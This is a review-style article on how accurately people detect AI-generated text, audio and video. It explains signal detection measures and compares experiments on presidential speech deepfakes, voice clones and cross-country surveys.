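# How Detection of Synthetic Content Varies Across Text, Audio and Video

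## Synthetic content, channels and how detection is measured

Synthetic content is text, sound or pictures that a generative AI system has produced or altered, such as a chatbot's product review, a phone call in a copied voice, or a video of a politician giving a speech that never happened. For most of a decade, researchers have tested how well people can tell it from genuine content. They have also tested classifiers, which are programs that output a score or verdict on whether an item is synthetic. The results range from no better than chance to nearly perfect. Some of this variation comes from the fakes themselves, and much of it comes from how researchers set up the tests and counted the answers.

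Content reaches a judge through one or more of three channels, which are written words, sound and moving pictures. A video of someone talking uses two of them, and captions add the third. Legal definitions differ in which channels they cover. The American definition, from President Biden's executive order on AI as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), covers images, video, audio and text. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a survey of technical countermeasures by Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts (2024), is based on the order's wording. The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "deep fake", which covers image, audio and video but not text, according to the definition quoted in Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026). Text falls under a separate duty. From 2 August 2026, publishers must label both deepfakes and AI-written text on public matters, according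 to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

Researchers use "deepfake" more narrowly still. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted face-swapped pornography. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 papers, and checked by hand 120 papers where the model's reasoning and answer disagreed. They found that 95% of the definitions meant putting one person's identity onto another, while only 6% included entirely machine-generated people. In detection experiments, a deepfake is usually synthetic audio or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

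### What the fakes are made of

Generated text is the simplest case. A language model writes the words, and a reader has only the wording to go on.

Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of synthetic speech in *What I See is What I Hear*. Text-to-speech turns a written script into new speech in the target's voice. Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording of someone else to the target's, keeping the original words, timing and emphasis. Either method can produce a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, often from a short sample of that person talking.

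Video fakes differ mainly in how much of an authentic recording they keep. A face swap puts a new identity on the person in the footage but keeps their head movements and expressions. Lip synchronisation keeps the person's identity but changes their mouth movements to fit different speech. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of multilingual fakes for testing classifiers, includes both types and a third, portrait animation, which generates the whole facial performance from a still portrait. Video can also be generated without any source footage. *TriDF* (2025), another test collection, includes talking heads generated from a soundtrack, people generated from a written description, and single photographs set in motion.

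Ordinary editing and synthetic content lie on a continuous scale. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from cropping and colour correction, through retouched faces and removed objects, to invented speeches and events. It applies the term "deepfake" where AI helps to create a believable false impression of who did what, when or where. Where content falls on the scale also affects the evidence available for judging it. As Pasternak and colleagues point out, altering a real recording can leave a mismatch between the changed channel and the untouched one, such as a cloned voice over lips that were saying something else. A clip that one system generated whole does not have this kind of mismatch.

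When only one channel of a clip is faked, detection depends on whether the judge can inspect that channel. Pasternak and colleagues showed 80 people, hearing and deaf, 30 talking-head clips each. Half were genuine, and the rest had faked sound, faked picture or both. The 17 participants with profound hearing loss and no cochlear implant judged 41% of the sound-only fakes to be fake, along with 33% of the genuine clips, a difference that could be due to chance. When the picture was faked as well, they caught 85%, about as many as hearing participants. Each person saw only two sound-only fakes, so the 41% is a rough estimate, but similar rates for sound-only fakes and genuine clips make sense for viewers who could not hear the sound.

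### Three ways of asking

Most experiments show people one item at a time and ask them whether it is real or fake. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published up to 2023 and found that this format was the most common. It resembles coming across a clip online, except that the question alerts people to the presence of fakes.

Other researchers show judges a real item and a fake one side by side and ask which is which. Judges can then compare the two, and because exactly one is fake, a general tendency to be too trusting or too suspicious cannot cause errors.

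Detection is hardest for viewers when nobody mentions fakes. Researchers play a video, ask something like "did you notice anything?", and count how many people bring up manipulation themselves. In the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, detection measured this way ranged from 0% to 83.5%. The 0% comes from an experiment in which participants had to say what they thought the study was about, and none of them suspected doctored video. The 83.5% is the share of crude face swaps in which viewers describing the quality reported visible faults, compared with 44% for good ones. These two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a viewer can notice a fault without concluding that the video is fake.

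Some political deepfake studies ask participants whether the speaker really made the statement. Viewers can answer correctly from what they know about the politician, without noticing anything wrong in the picture.

### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Detection accuracy is the share of all items, real and fake, that a judge classifies correctly. It depends on both the hit rate, which is the share of fake items that the judge calls fake, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of real items that the judge calls fake. A judge who misses a fake may believe a lie, and one who raises a false alarm may reject true evidence. People caught on genuine recordings can exploit false alarms by claiming that the recording is synthetic, which is known as the liar's dividend.

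The names for these errors vary between papers. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), which measured 24 viewers' brain activity and eye movements, reports a "false positive rate" of 26.7%, meaning the share of manipulated clips that viewers accepted as genuine. In the terms just defined, that is a hit rate of 73.3%. Somoray and colleagues use "false negative" for both kinds of error within one review. Anyone comparing two papers therefore has to check which error each rate refers to.

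Accuracy also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are fake. If 10 of 1,000 videos are fake, a judge who answers "real" every time is 99% accurate but catches no fakes. A judge who catches 73% of fakes and wrongly flags 28% of real videos is only 72% accurate, despite finding about seven of the ten fakes, because they also flag about 277 real videos. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, and at low prevalence it can rank judges in the wrong order.

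### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell real items from fakes and their readiness to answer "fake". It assumes that each item seems fake to the judge to some degree, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for fakes centered higher on the scale. The judge sets a threshold and calls every item above it fake.

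Two numbers describe this picture:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell real from fake. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the judge needs more evidence before saying "fake", and a negative c means the judge says it readily.

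Take a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 28%, roughly what Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, measured for people watching silent clips without distraction. Then z(73%) is 0.613 and z(28%) is −0.583. That gives d′ = 0.613 + 0.583 = 1.196, and c = −½ (0.613 − 0.583) = −0.015, which is as good as no leaning at all. (Josephs and colleagues report a d′ of 1.29 because they worked it out for each participant and then averaged. Since z is not a straight line, the two methods give slightly different answers.)

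Suppose a stricter judge has the same sensitivity, so d′ is still 1.196, but c is 0.5. Rearranging the formulas gives z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c = 0.098 and z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c = −1.098, which correspond to a hit rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 14%.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy, half fake | Accuracy, 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 73% | 28% | 1.2 | 0.0 | 72.5% | 72% |
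| Strict | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 70% | 86% |
| Always answers "real" | 0% | 0% | none | none | 50% | 99% |

The two judges are equally good at distinguishing fakes from real content but differ in how much evidence they require, so hit rates alone make the strict judge look much worse. Training a judge to look harder might raise d′, while telling them to be more suspicious changes only c, which produces more hits but also more false alarms.

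In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants were right 88% of the time, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants 76%. Their hit rates were close (87% and 82.5%), but their false alarm rates were 11% and 30%, so most of the gap in accuracy came from genuine clips that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants judged to be fake. This group had a lower d′ (1.47 against 2.35) and a criterion of −0.20, which indicates a bias towards answering "fake".

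Classifiers usually output a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold above which an item counts as fake. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers can also calculate AUC from human ratings on a scale. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most fakes if its threshold is too high.

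The side-by-side test also measures the AUC, because choosing the fake from a pair means ranking one fake against one real item. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the AUC equals the proportion whose z is d′/√2. For the balanced judge that is 80%, so the same ability produces a score of 72.5% on single items and 80% on pairs. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people in both formats on still photographs of faces. With images from GRAM-HD, a 2023 face generator, untrained participants averaged about 72% on single images and 79% on pairs, almost exactly the gap the formula predicts. Pairs were easier for four of the five generators they tried. A paper reporting 79% from pairs and a paper reporting 72% from single items may therefore have found the same ability to detect fakes.

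### Truth bias and calibration

Truth bias is the tendency to answer "real" when unsure. In signal detection terms it is a positive criterion, and one study that Somoray and colleagues reviewed linked it to mistaking deepfakes for real video. It may be weaker in the laboratory than in ordinary life, where people are not told to look for fakes. The baseline viewers in the study by Josephs and colleagues and the hearing participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues knew they were looking for fakes, and both groups had criteria close to zero.

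Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge who feels 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups judgments by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success in each group, and averages the gaps. Pasternak and colleagues found an error of 0.022, or about two percentage points, for hearing participants and 0.100 for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. When deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were confident, they were wrong 18% of the time, against 7% for hearing participants. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested viewers on videos of well-known people, and some viewers may have overrated their skill because they recognised the face. If a reviewer's confidence does not track accuracy, nobody can use it to tell which verdicts need a second look.

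### Why results from different years are hard to compare

The obvious reason is that generators change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content became harder to tell from real content in the year after January 2025. But images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, untrained people judged single images from StyleGAN2 (2020) with about 57% accuracy, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) with 89%, and from the image generator in GPT-5 (2025) with 78%. The newer systems gave faces a polished, idealised look that people noticed. Part of the difference may also come from the real photographs used for comparison. They were from FFHQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN2's face model, so the StyleGAN2 images shared their style, unlike the newer ones.

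The fakes in a study can also be older than its publication date suggests. Josephs and colleagues' 2024 study used face swaps from a 2019 dataset. Pasternak and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, used fakes made with open-source tools available in early 2025.

Scores also depend on which fakes researchers choose to show. Josephs and colleagues removed clips with glaring faults and clips that nobody could have told from the original, and removing the second group raises scores. Pasternak and colleagues generated over a thousand candidates and discarded those with visible or audible failures, which lowers scores. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second clips, so its 271 participants had no voice to judge and little time to notice a mistake. They did badly on the best fakes, and it is hard to say how much of that was due to the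 generator and how much to the format.

Test conditions tend to inflate detection accuracy. In a typical experiment half the items are fake, people know it, and they can take as long as they like. Josephs and colleagues argue that such settings overstate how well people do while browsing, where fakes are rarer and attention is short. Their own baseline test also told participants after each of its 100 clips whether they had been right, which may have helped them learn during the test. Instruction can improve accuracy. In a study by Guo and colleagues, accuracy on single images from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator, rose from 65% to 79% after participants watched a short video and answered five practice questions with explained answers. General advice about all five generators did not always help, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 accuracy on single images fell from 88% to 81%.

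## Experiments that present the same speech as text, sound or video

If one study tests people on fake articles and another on fake phone calls, a difference in accuracy may come from the particular articles and calls rather than from reading or listening. Researchers can avoid this by presenting the same speech to some people as a transcript, to others as an audio recording and to others as a video. Some studies that did this found that adding sound or video helps people catch fakes, and others found that it makes no difference.

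### Two predictions about adding channels

The realism heuristic is the idea, from communication research, that people trust sound and moving pictures more than text because they more closely resemble the real world. Chadwick, summarising a study of a doctored Obama video, adds that familiar kinds of footage are easy to take in, and that this ease makes people more likely to believe the content whether or not it is true. On this view, a fabricated speech should fool more people as a video than as a transcript.

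Cue combination predicts the opposite. Every channel of a fake can contain traces of how someone made it, so a judge with more channels has more evidence. The size of the gain follows from the bell-curve model. Suppose the picture gives the judge an impression of fakeness x₁ and the voice gives an impression x₂. Both vary randomly from item to item with a standard deviation of 1. For real items both average 0, and for fakes they average d′₁ and d′₂. If the random variation in the two is independent, the logarithm of the odds that the item is fake, when half of all items are, is

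d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂ − ½(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The best strategy is therefore to add the two impressions, giving each a weight equal to its own d′. This weighted sum averages 0 for real items and d′₁² + d′₂² for fakes, and its variance is also d′₁² + d′₂². Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives

d′ combined = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For example, two channels that each have a d′ of 1 have a combined d′ of 1.41. If half the test items are fake and the judge doesn't favor either answer, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a distance back into a proportion. Accuracy then rises from 69% with one channel to 76% with both. A channel with no useful evidence has a d′ of 0 and leaves the combined d′ unchanged.

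Both predictions can be true, because the realism heuristic concerns the criterion and cue combination concerns sensitivity. Video might make people more willing to answer "real" while also helping them tell real from fake. An experiment needs both real and fabricated speeches in every format to separate the two effects.

### Five experiments on presidential speeches

The largest set of such experiments comes from Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They recruited 2,215 Americans through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Most of the material came from a set of 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half real and half fabricated, lasting 21 seconds on average. Half of the real speeches and half of the fake ones matched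 what the public thinks the politician believes, so plausibility alone was a poor guide to whether a speech was real.

The fakes in the first experiment were only partly synthetic. Professional voice actors read invented scripts, and the lip-synchronisation program Wav2Lip altered the president's mouth in authentic footage to match. Anyone judging the sound therefore had to detect a human impressionist rather than a voice clone.

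**Experiment 1a** ran in March and April 2021 with 501 people. Each speech appeared in one of seven formats: a transcript, or sound, silent video or video with sound, each with or without subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Accuracy was 57% on transcripts, 64% on silent video, 81% on sound and 86% on video with sound. Subtitles raised accuracy on silent video to 69% but did not change it on video with sound. The extra channels improved accuracy on fabricated speeches more than on real ones.

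Experiment 1b was an open version of the same test, taken by 41,313 visitors who found the website through search engines or the news. About three quarters of them were from outside the United States. The formats ranked in the same order, but accuracy on transcripts was only 43%, worse than guessing. Judging transcripts by whether they fit the politician's views would have given the right answer half the time, so something else in the wording must have misled readers.

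**Experiment 2**, in June 2023, showed 302 people only videos with sound. Groh and colleagues had improved the fakes and made each one twice, once with a voice actor and once with text-to-speech trained on the president's voice. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one, and accepted 86% of the real speeches as real. When tested individually, 5 of the 16 fakes were significantly harder to catch with the synthetic voice. So by 2023, a voice clone of a president was a better imitation than a professional actor, at least for some scripts.

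**Experiment 3** repeated the comparison of channels that month with 1,006 people, using the text-to-speech fakes. Nobody received feedback or knew how many speeches were fake. Accuracy was 58% on transcripts, 62% on silent video with subtitles, 65% on sound alone and 74% on video with sound.

| Format | Experiment 1a, actors' voices, 2021 | Experiment 1b, same clips, 2021–22 | Experiment 3, synthetic voices, 2023 |
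|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | not tested |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Sound | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

The benefit of sound fell the most between 2021 and 2023. Hearing the speech instead of reading it raised accuracy by 24 percentage points when an actor voiced it and by 7 when the voice came from text-to-speech. Feedback, which only the 2021 participants received, may explain a little of this drop, since accuracy in Experiment 1a rose by about 0.12 points with each item, or roughly 4 points over the whole test.

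The realism heuristic poorly predicts how participants judged these fabricated speeches. Among participants who saw few fakes in Experiment 3, video with sound raised the hit rate by 27 points compared with transcripts, and raised the share of real speeches accepted by 12 points. If video made fakes more believable, the hit rate should have fallen as channels were added. Accuracy was significantly higher on video with sound than on the transcript for 21 of the 32 speeches.

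Experiment 3 also varied how many of the 20 speeches were fake, showing some participants 4 fakes and others 16. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 points better on real speeches and 5.8 points worse on fake ones, so they answered "fake" less readily. An ideal judge who knew that fakes were common would answer "fake" more readily, because weaker evidence would be enough to justify it. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect such a high rate of fakes. Someone who assumes that about half the speeches are genuine, and gets no feedback, might well become reluctant to answer "fake" after doing so ten times in a row.

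**Experiment 4** is the closest in the set to a direct test of the realism heuristic. In it, 206 participants judged 16 authentic speeches, spoken either by the president or by an actor using the same words, and had to say which voice it was. Some clips were sound only. Others included the original footage whichever voice was used, so the picture contained no clue.

With sound alone, people recognised the actor about 85% of the time and the president 76% of the time. With the footage added, they recognised the actor about 75% of the time and the president 84%. Overall accuracy stayed at 80%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 in both conditions, while the criterion moved from −0.17 to +0.17. Authentic footage made people more willing to believe the voice that came with it, whether it was the president's or the actor's, but did not change how well they could tell the two apart. This pattern is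 expected if the realism heuristic applies to the criterion and cue combination applies to sensitivity.

In **Experiment 5**, in December 2023, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each item, without mentioning fakes. Three of the researchers marked which answers expressed suspicion. For video with sound, 32.4% of answers about fake speeches did, against 6% of answers about real ones. The shares were 13.0% and 8.6% for sound alone, and 7.3% and 4.8% for transcripts. For silent video, the share for fakes was about 10 percentage points higher than for transcripts.

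Much of the gap between these hit rates and the 74% accuracy in Experiment 3 comes from a stricter criterion. A hit rate of 32.4% with a false alarm rate of 6% gives a d′ of 1.1, not far below the 1.3 implied by 74% accuracy. Unprompted viewers could tell fakes from real speeches nearly as well as prompted viewers, but they needed much more evidence before they mentioned it. For sound alone, however, d′ was only 0.24 without a prompt and about 0.8 with one, so listeners seem to have needed the prompt to make use of what they heard.

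The coding adds some uncertainty to this, because the three researchers agreed well on answers about video but poorly on answers about transcripts, where a phrase like "I'm not sure Biden said this" could mean several things. Participants also had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write 50 characters, which is more attention than most posts get. Half of them first saw an obvious fake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape as he speaks. Seeing it raised later suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 points and of fake ones by 7.4, although the rise for fakes could be due to chance. It therefore appears to have made people more suspicious in general.

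### Putting the numbers into the formula

Accuracy on silent video and on sound can be converted to d′ to predict accuracy on video with sound. In Experiment 1a, accuracy was 64% on silent video, which gives a d′ of 0.72, and 81% on sound, which gives 1.76. Combining the two gives √(0.72² + 1.76²) = 1.90, which predicts an accuracy of Φ(0.95), or 83%. Participants reached 86% on video with sound.

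The same calculation works for Experiment 3, where pooling the two prevalence groups gives a set that is about half fake. Silent video with subtitles has a d′ of 0.61 and sound has 0.77, which combine to 0.98, or a predicted accuracy of 69%. Participants reached 74%. Even the 69% prediction is too high, because the subtitles and the soundtrack contain the same words and the formula counts them twice. Subtracting the squared d′ of the transcript once (0.40²) lowers the prediction to 67%.

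| Channels combined | d′ of the parts | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a: transcript and silent video | 0.35 and 0.72 | 66% | 69% |
| Experiment 1a: silent video and sound | 0.72 and 1.76 | 83% | 86% |
| Experiment 3: subtitled silent video and sound | 0.61 and 0.77 | 69% | 74% |
| Experiment 3: the same, words counted once | 0.61 and 0.77, less 0.40 | 67% | 74% |

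In every row, people did better than the formula predicts and better than they could have by relying on the best single channel. The combined clip seems to contain something helpful that is missing from both the silent video and the soundtrack alone.

### Whether a mismatch between voice and lips explains the excess

The obvious candidate is the fit between sound and picture. Only a viewer with sound can check whether the lips close on a "b" or whether the face looks as agitated as the voice sounds. If the fit is a third independent cue, its d′ would have to be about 1.0 to explain Experiment 1a and about 0.9 to explain Experiment 3. These figures are surprisingly close, and they would make the fit a better clue than the silent picture in both experiments, and better than the synthetic voice in 2023.

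Newer evidence supports this idea. When Pasternak and colleagues asked participants to explain each verdict, the match between sound and lips was the only kind of reason that was both common and reliable for real and fake clips. Those who cited it were right on 86% of real clips and 87% of manipulated ones. Participants cited it more often for text-to-speech (45% of judgments) than for voice conversion (29%), probably because voice conversion keeps the original speaker's timing, so the sound matches the lips more closely.

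Their hit rates also show how much the mismatch may matter. Hearing participants caught 90.3% of clips with only the sound faked, 85.5% of clips with only the picture faked, and 87.1% of clips with both faked. If the two channels had provided independent cues, participants should have caught about 98% of the clips with both faked, but the actual rate was between the rates for one faked channel. One explanation is that a single faked channel clashes with the authentic one, and that much of this clash disappears when both are faked to match. The 98% is more an upper limit than a forecast, because the sound-only estimate is rough and some viewers will miss even obvious fakes when they aren't paying attention.

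Experiment 4 fits the same account. The actors spoke the same words over authentic footage, and the picture did not improve sensitivity, so any mismatch between their voices and the lips must have been too slight to help.

The excess also may not be real, at least in Experiment 1a. Groh and colleagues report 85–86% for video with sound in their results but 82% in their discussion, and at 82% the excess disappears. Each format also had only about 2,300 judgments, so the 64% for silent video has a margin of error of about two points.

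A more serious problem is that the formula applies to one judge and one kind of clip, while the published accuracies average over hundreds of people and 32 speeches. Because Φ is a curve, average accuracies do not combine the way d′ values do. Suppose the picture has a d′ of 1.5 for half the speeches and 0 for the rest, while the voice has a d′ of 1.0 for half and 2.9 for the rest. Their average accuracies would be 64% and 81%, matching Experiment 1a. For the two together, the formula predicts 87% if the picture is informative only where the voice is weak, 82% if it is informative only where the voice is strong, and 85% if the two are unrelated. An accuracy of 86% therefore does not require a third cue if the strengths of the picture and voice vary between clips.

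Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that detecting fake faces and detecting fake voices are separate abilities. This makes it more reasonable to treat faces and voices as independent sources of evidence. It also means that some people will be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other, which pooled accuracies don't show.

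The larger gap in Experiment 3 is harder to dismiss. If the same calculation assumes an extreme spread, in which half the clips give no evidence in a given channel, it predicts about 72% when the picture and voice are unrelated. The prediction reaches 77% only if each is informative exactly where the other is useless. The 74% that participants achieved therefore suggests either that the clips were very uneven, with strong pictures tending to go with weak voices, or that the fit between voice and lips made a real contribution. Groh and colleagues have deposited the individual responses, so someone could run the calculation clip by clip, which would do much to settle the question.

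Another possibility is that most of the randomness in people's judgments may arise when they make a decision, rather than in what they see and hear. The d′ values would then add directly instead of as squares, which predicts 89% accuracy for Experiment 1a and 76% for Experiment 3. The observed accuracies fall between the two rules' predictions in both experiments, so this explanation would also fit, without assuming that people use lip movements.

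### An experiment that found no difference between channels

Barari, Lucas and Munger reached a different conclusion in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, first posted as a preprint in 2021. In autumn 2020 they showed a feed of political news to a nationally representative sample of more than 5,700 Americans. Most participants' feeds included a made-up scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as text, audio, a deepfake video or a comedy skit that made the impersonation clear. A professional impersonator performed the scenes in a kitchen like the one in Warren's own campaign videos, and industry partners helped turn the footage into deepfakes.

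The share of people who believed the scandal barely changed with the format. In the final version, it was 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Nieman Lab quoted slightly different figures from the preprint, with 47% for video, 48% for audio, 43% for text and 30% for the skit. Contrary to both predictions, video was no more convincing than text and no easier to catch.

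Part of the disagreement with Groh and colleagues comes from the measure. Barari and colleagues compared channels using only fabricated scandals, with no real counterpart in each format, so they measured one minus the hit rate. Groups with equal hit rates can differ in sensitivity. For example, readers of the Warren story could have the d′ that Groh and colleagues' participants had on transcripts in Experiment 3 (0.40), and its viewers the d′ for video with sound (1.29), and both groups would still believe 42% of fakes if the viewers' criterion were about 0.44 higher. In Experiment 4, adding authentic footage to the sound raised the criterion by about 0.34. Video may therefore have given Barari and colleagues' participants better evidence and also made them more trusting, with the two effects cancelling out. Without real scandals in each format, nobody can distinguish this from video having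 no effect.

The studies also asked different questions. Groh and colleagues asked people to judge several speeches in a row as fabricated or not. Barari and colleagues put one false story in a feed of real ones and then asked how far people believed it. People who read a headline about a politician mostly judge whether the event could have happened, and a video of it doesn't change that question much. Barari and colleagues had also written the scandals to sound plausible for Warren, which makes the content more persuasive and the format less important.

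The items were also fewer and of one type. All of the scandals concerned the same politician, and the fakes were made with a professional impersonator and commercial help. The fakes by Groh and colleagues in 2021 were lip-synchronised clips of two of the most familiar voices in America, and listeners can compare a familiar voice with their memory of it.

Some clips appeared in both projects, and the results show how much the task matters. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, the same people sorted eight news videos into real and fake, with 55% accuracy according to the preprint. Groh and colleagues used 12 of the clips in their Experiment 2 in 2023, and their participants judged about 84% of them correctly. These participants had to watch at least 15 seconds before answering, and 85% had seen deepfakes before. Some had probably also seen the clips already, since four of the six fakes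 were on YouTube.

A clip's content mattered as much as its production quality. Barari and colleagues' participants spotted a deepfake of Trump resigning 89% of the time, but one of Hillary Clinton making an ordinary point about tax only 21% of the time. A real clip of Barack Obama talking to the Russian president, caught by a live microphone, fooled viewers in both studies. WashU reports that 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed it was real, and Groh and colleagues' participants misjudged it more often than any other real video. Partisanship affected judgments of real clips more than judgments of fakes, so an experiment that uses only fakes would miss much of partisanship's effect.

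### Earlier evidence that people believe video more than text

Other experiments do support the realism heuristic. Groh and colleagues cite one in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or read aloud. According to Tech Policy Press, Wittenberg and colleagues surveyed more than 7,500 people in spring 2021, showing some a video and others a transcript. The videos were 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, according to MIT News. Viewers were modestly more likely than readers to believe the events had happened, and video's advantage in persuasion was even smaller.

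These results conflict less with the deepfake results than they appear to. Wittenberg and colleagues used existing videos with no generator traces, so the footage could only strengthen viewers' belief that the event had happened. Adding authentic footage in Groh and colleagues' Experiment 4 had the same effect. The realism heuristic seems to apply when the picture gives no evidence of fakery, but the fakes in Experiments 1 and 3 contained visible evidence. If so, video should become more deceptive as generators improve, because fakes will show fewer traces while viewers continue to trust video.

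Studies that did use deepfakes have found mixed effects on belief. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review, found only six that compared deepfakes with text or with text and photographs. Two found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text, and two found them no more credible than text. Two others found them more credible and more vivid.

### Newer generators

Recent experiments that present one story in several formats have mostly measured belief and reputation, not detection. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos did substantial damage to the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. Barari and colleagues found that the Warren deepfake lowered opinions of her only slightly more than text did, a difference that could have been due to chance. Dan's result is less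 likely to depend on a single well-made clip, because the study used several fake messages instead of one politician's scandals.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an Irish experiment, tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate had made quickly with online tools. The 443 participants received invented stories about Simon Harris, then deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald as text, synthetic audio or video, mixed with true news items. The deepfakes planted false memories, but according to PsyPost they may be no better at fooling people than plain text. The group for each format was small, and forming a false memory of a story is different from failing to identify it as fake when asked.

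The newest detection figures come from studies of a single format. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on silent five-second clips of someone speaking in public, with fakes made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. People caught 52.6% of the fakes and accepted 76.0% of the real clips. These rates give a d′ of 0.77 and would mean 64% accuracy on an even mix, which is better than chance despite the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. Participants in Experiment 1a had the same accuracy on silent video in 2021.

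That match does not mean that visual fakes stayed equally hard to detect for five years. The 2021 fakes altered only the mouth of a president familiar from television, and the clips lasted four times as long as the new ones. Shykula and colleagues also found that people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections and accepted real clips at similar rates, so the new text-to-video fakes are harder to detect.

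Newer synthetic voices are also harder for listeners to judge without help. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people judged voice clips with 68% accuracy from sound alone and 75% with a video playing alongside. If both channels kept weakening, to 64% for the picture and 65% for the voice, the formula would give a combined accuracy of about 70%, assuming the channels are independent. Checking whether the sound and picture match could raise that figure, but a system that generates both together could remove much of the mismatch.

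## Surveys and pooled reviews that compare channels

The same-speech experiments hold the content constant, but most of their material comes from a few American politicians. Surveys cover a much wider range of material, including news articles, strangers' faces, photographs of food and speech in more than a dozen languages. But each channel contains different items from different generators, so gaps between channels are harder to interpret. Pooled reviews average the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of any one team's choices, but many of those studies tested only one channel.

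### News articles, voices and faces in three countries

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert et al., 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each participant judged either voice recordings, photographs of faces or short news articles. Half of the items were machine-made, but participants knew only that the set was mixed. They rated each item from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human). The researchers excluded people who finished unusually fast or slowly, or who gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609.

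The voices came from Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, and the faces from StyleGAN2. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote each article from the headline and summary of a real one.

| Accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| News articles | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Faces | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |

Only the German voices stand out as easier to detect. This probably reflects a weaker generator rather than better listeners, since Frank and colleagues thought the synthetic German recordings sounded more robotic and noisier than the others.

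American and Chinese listeners were almost equally accurate but answered very differently. Americans rated 72% of the synthetic recordings and 74% of the real ones as human. Counting every other rating as "fake" gives a d′ of 0.04 and a criterion of 0.61, which is a strong truth bias. Chinese listeners rated 55% of the synthetic recordings and 58% of the real ones as human, for a d′ of 0.08 and a criterion of 0.16. Neither group could hear the difference. But a survey that used only fakes would have produced hit rates of 45% in China and 28% in the United States, which might have suggested that Chinese listeners were much better at detecting them.

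Personal traits mostly had the same effects across media. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, caught more fakes in all three kinds of media but also rejected more real items. People who trusted others more caught fewer fakes and rejected fewer real items.

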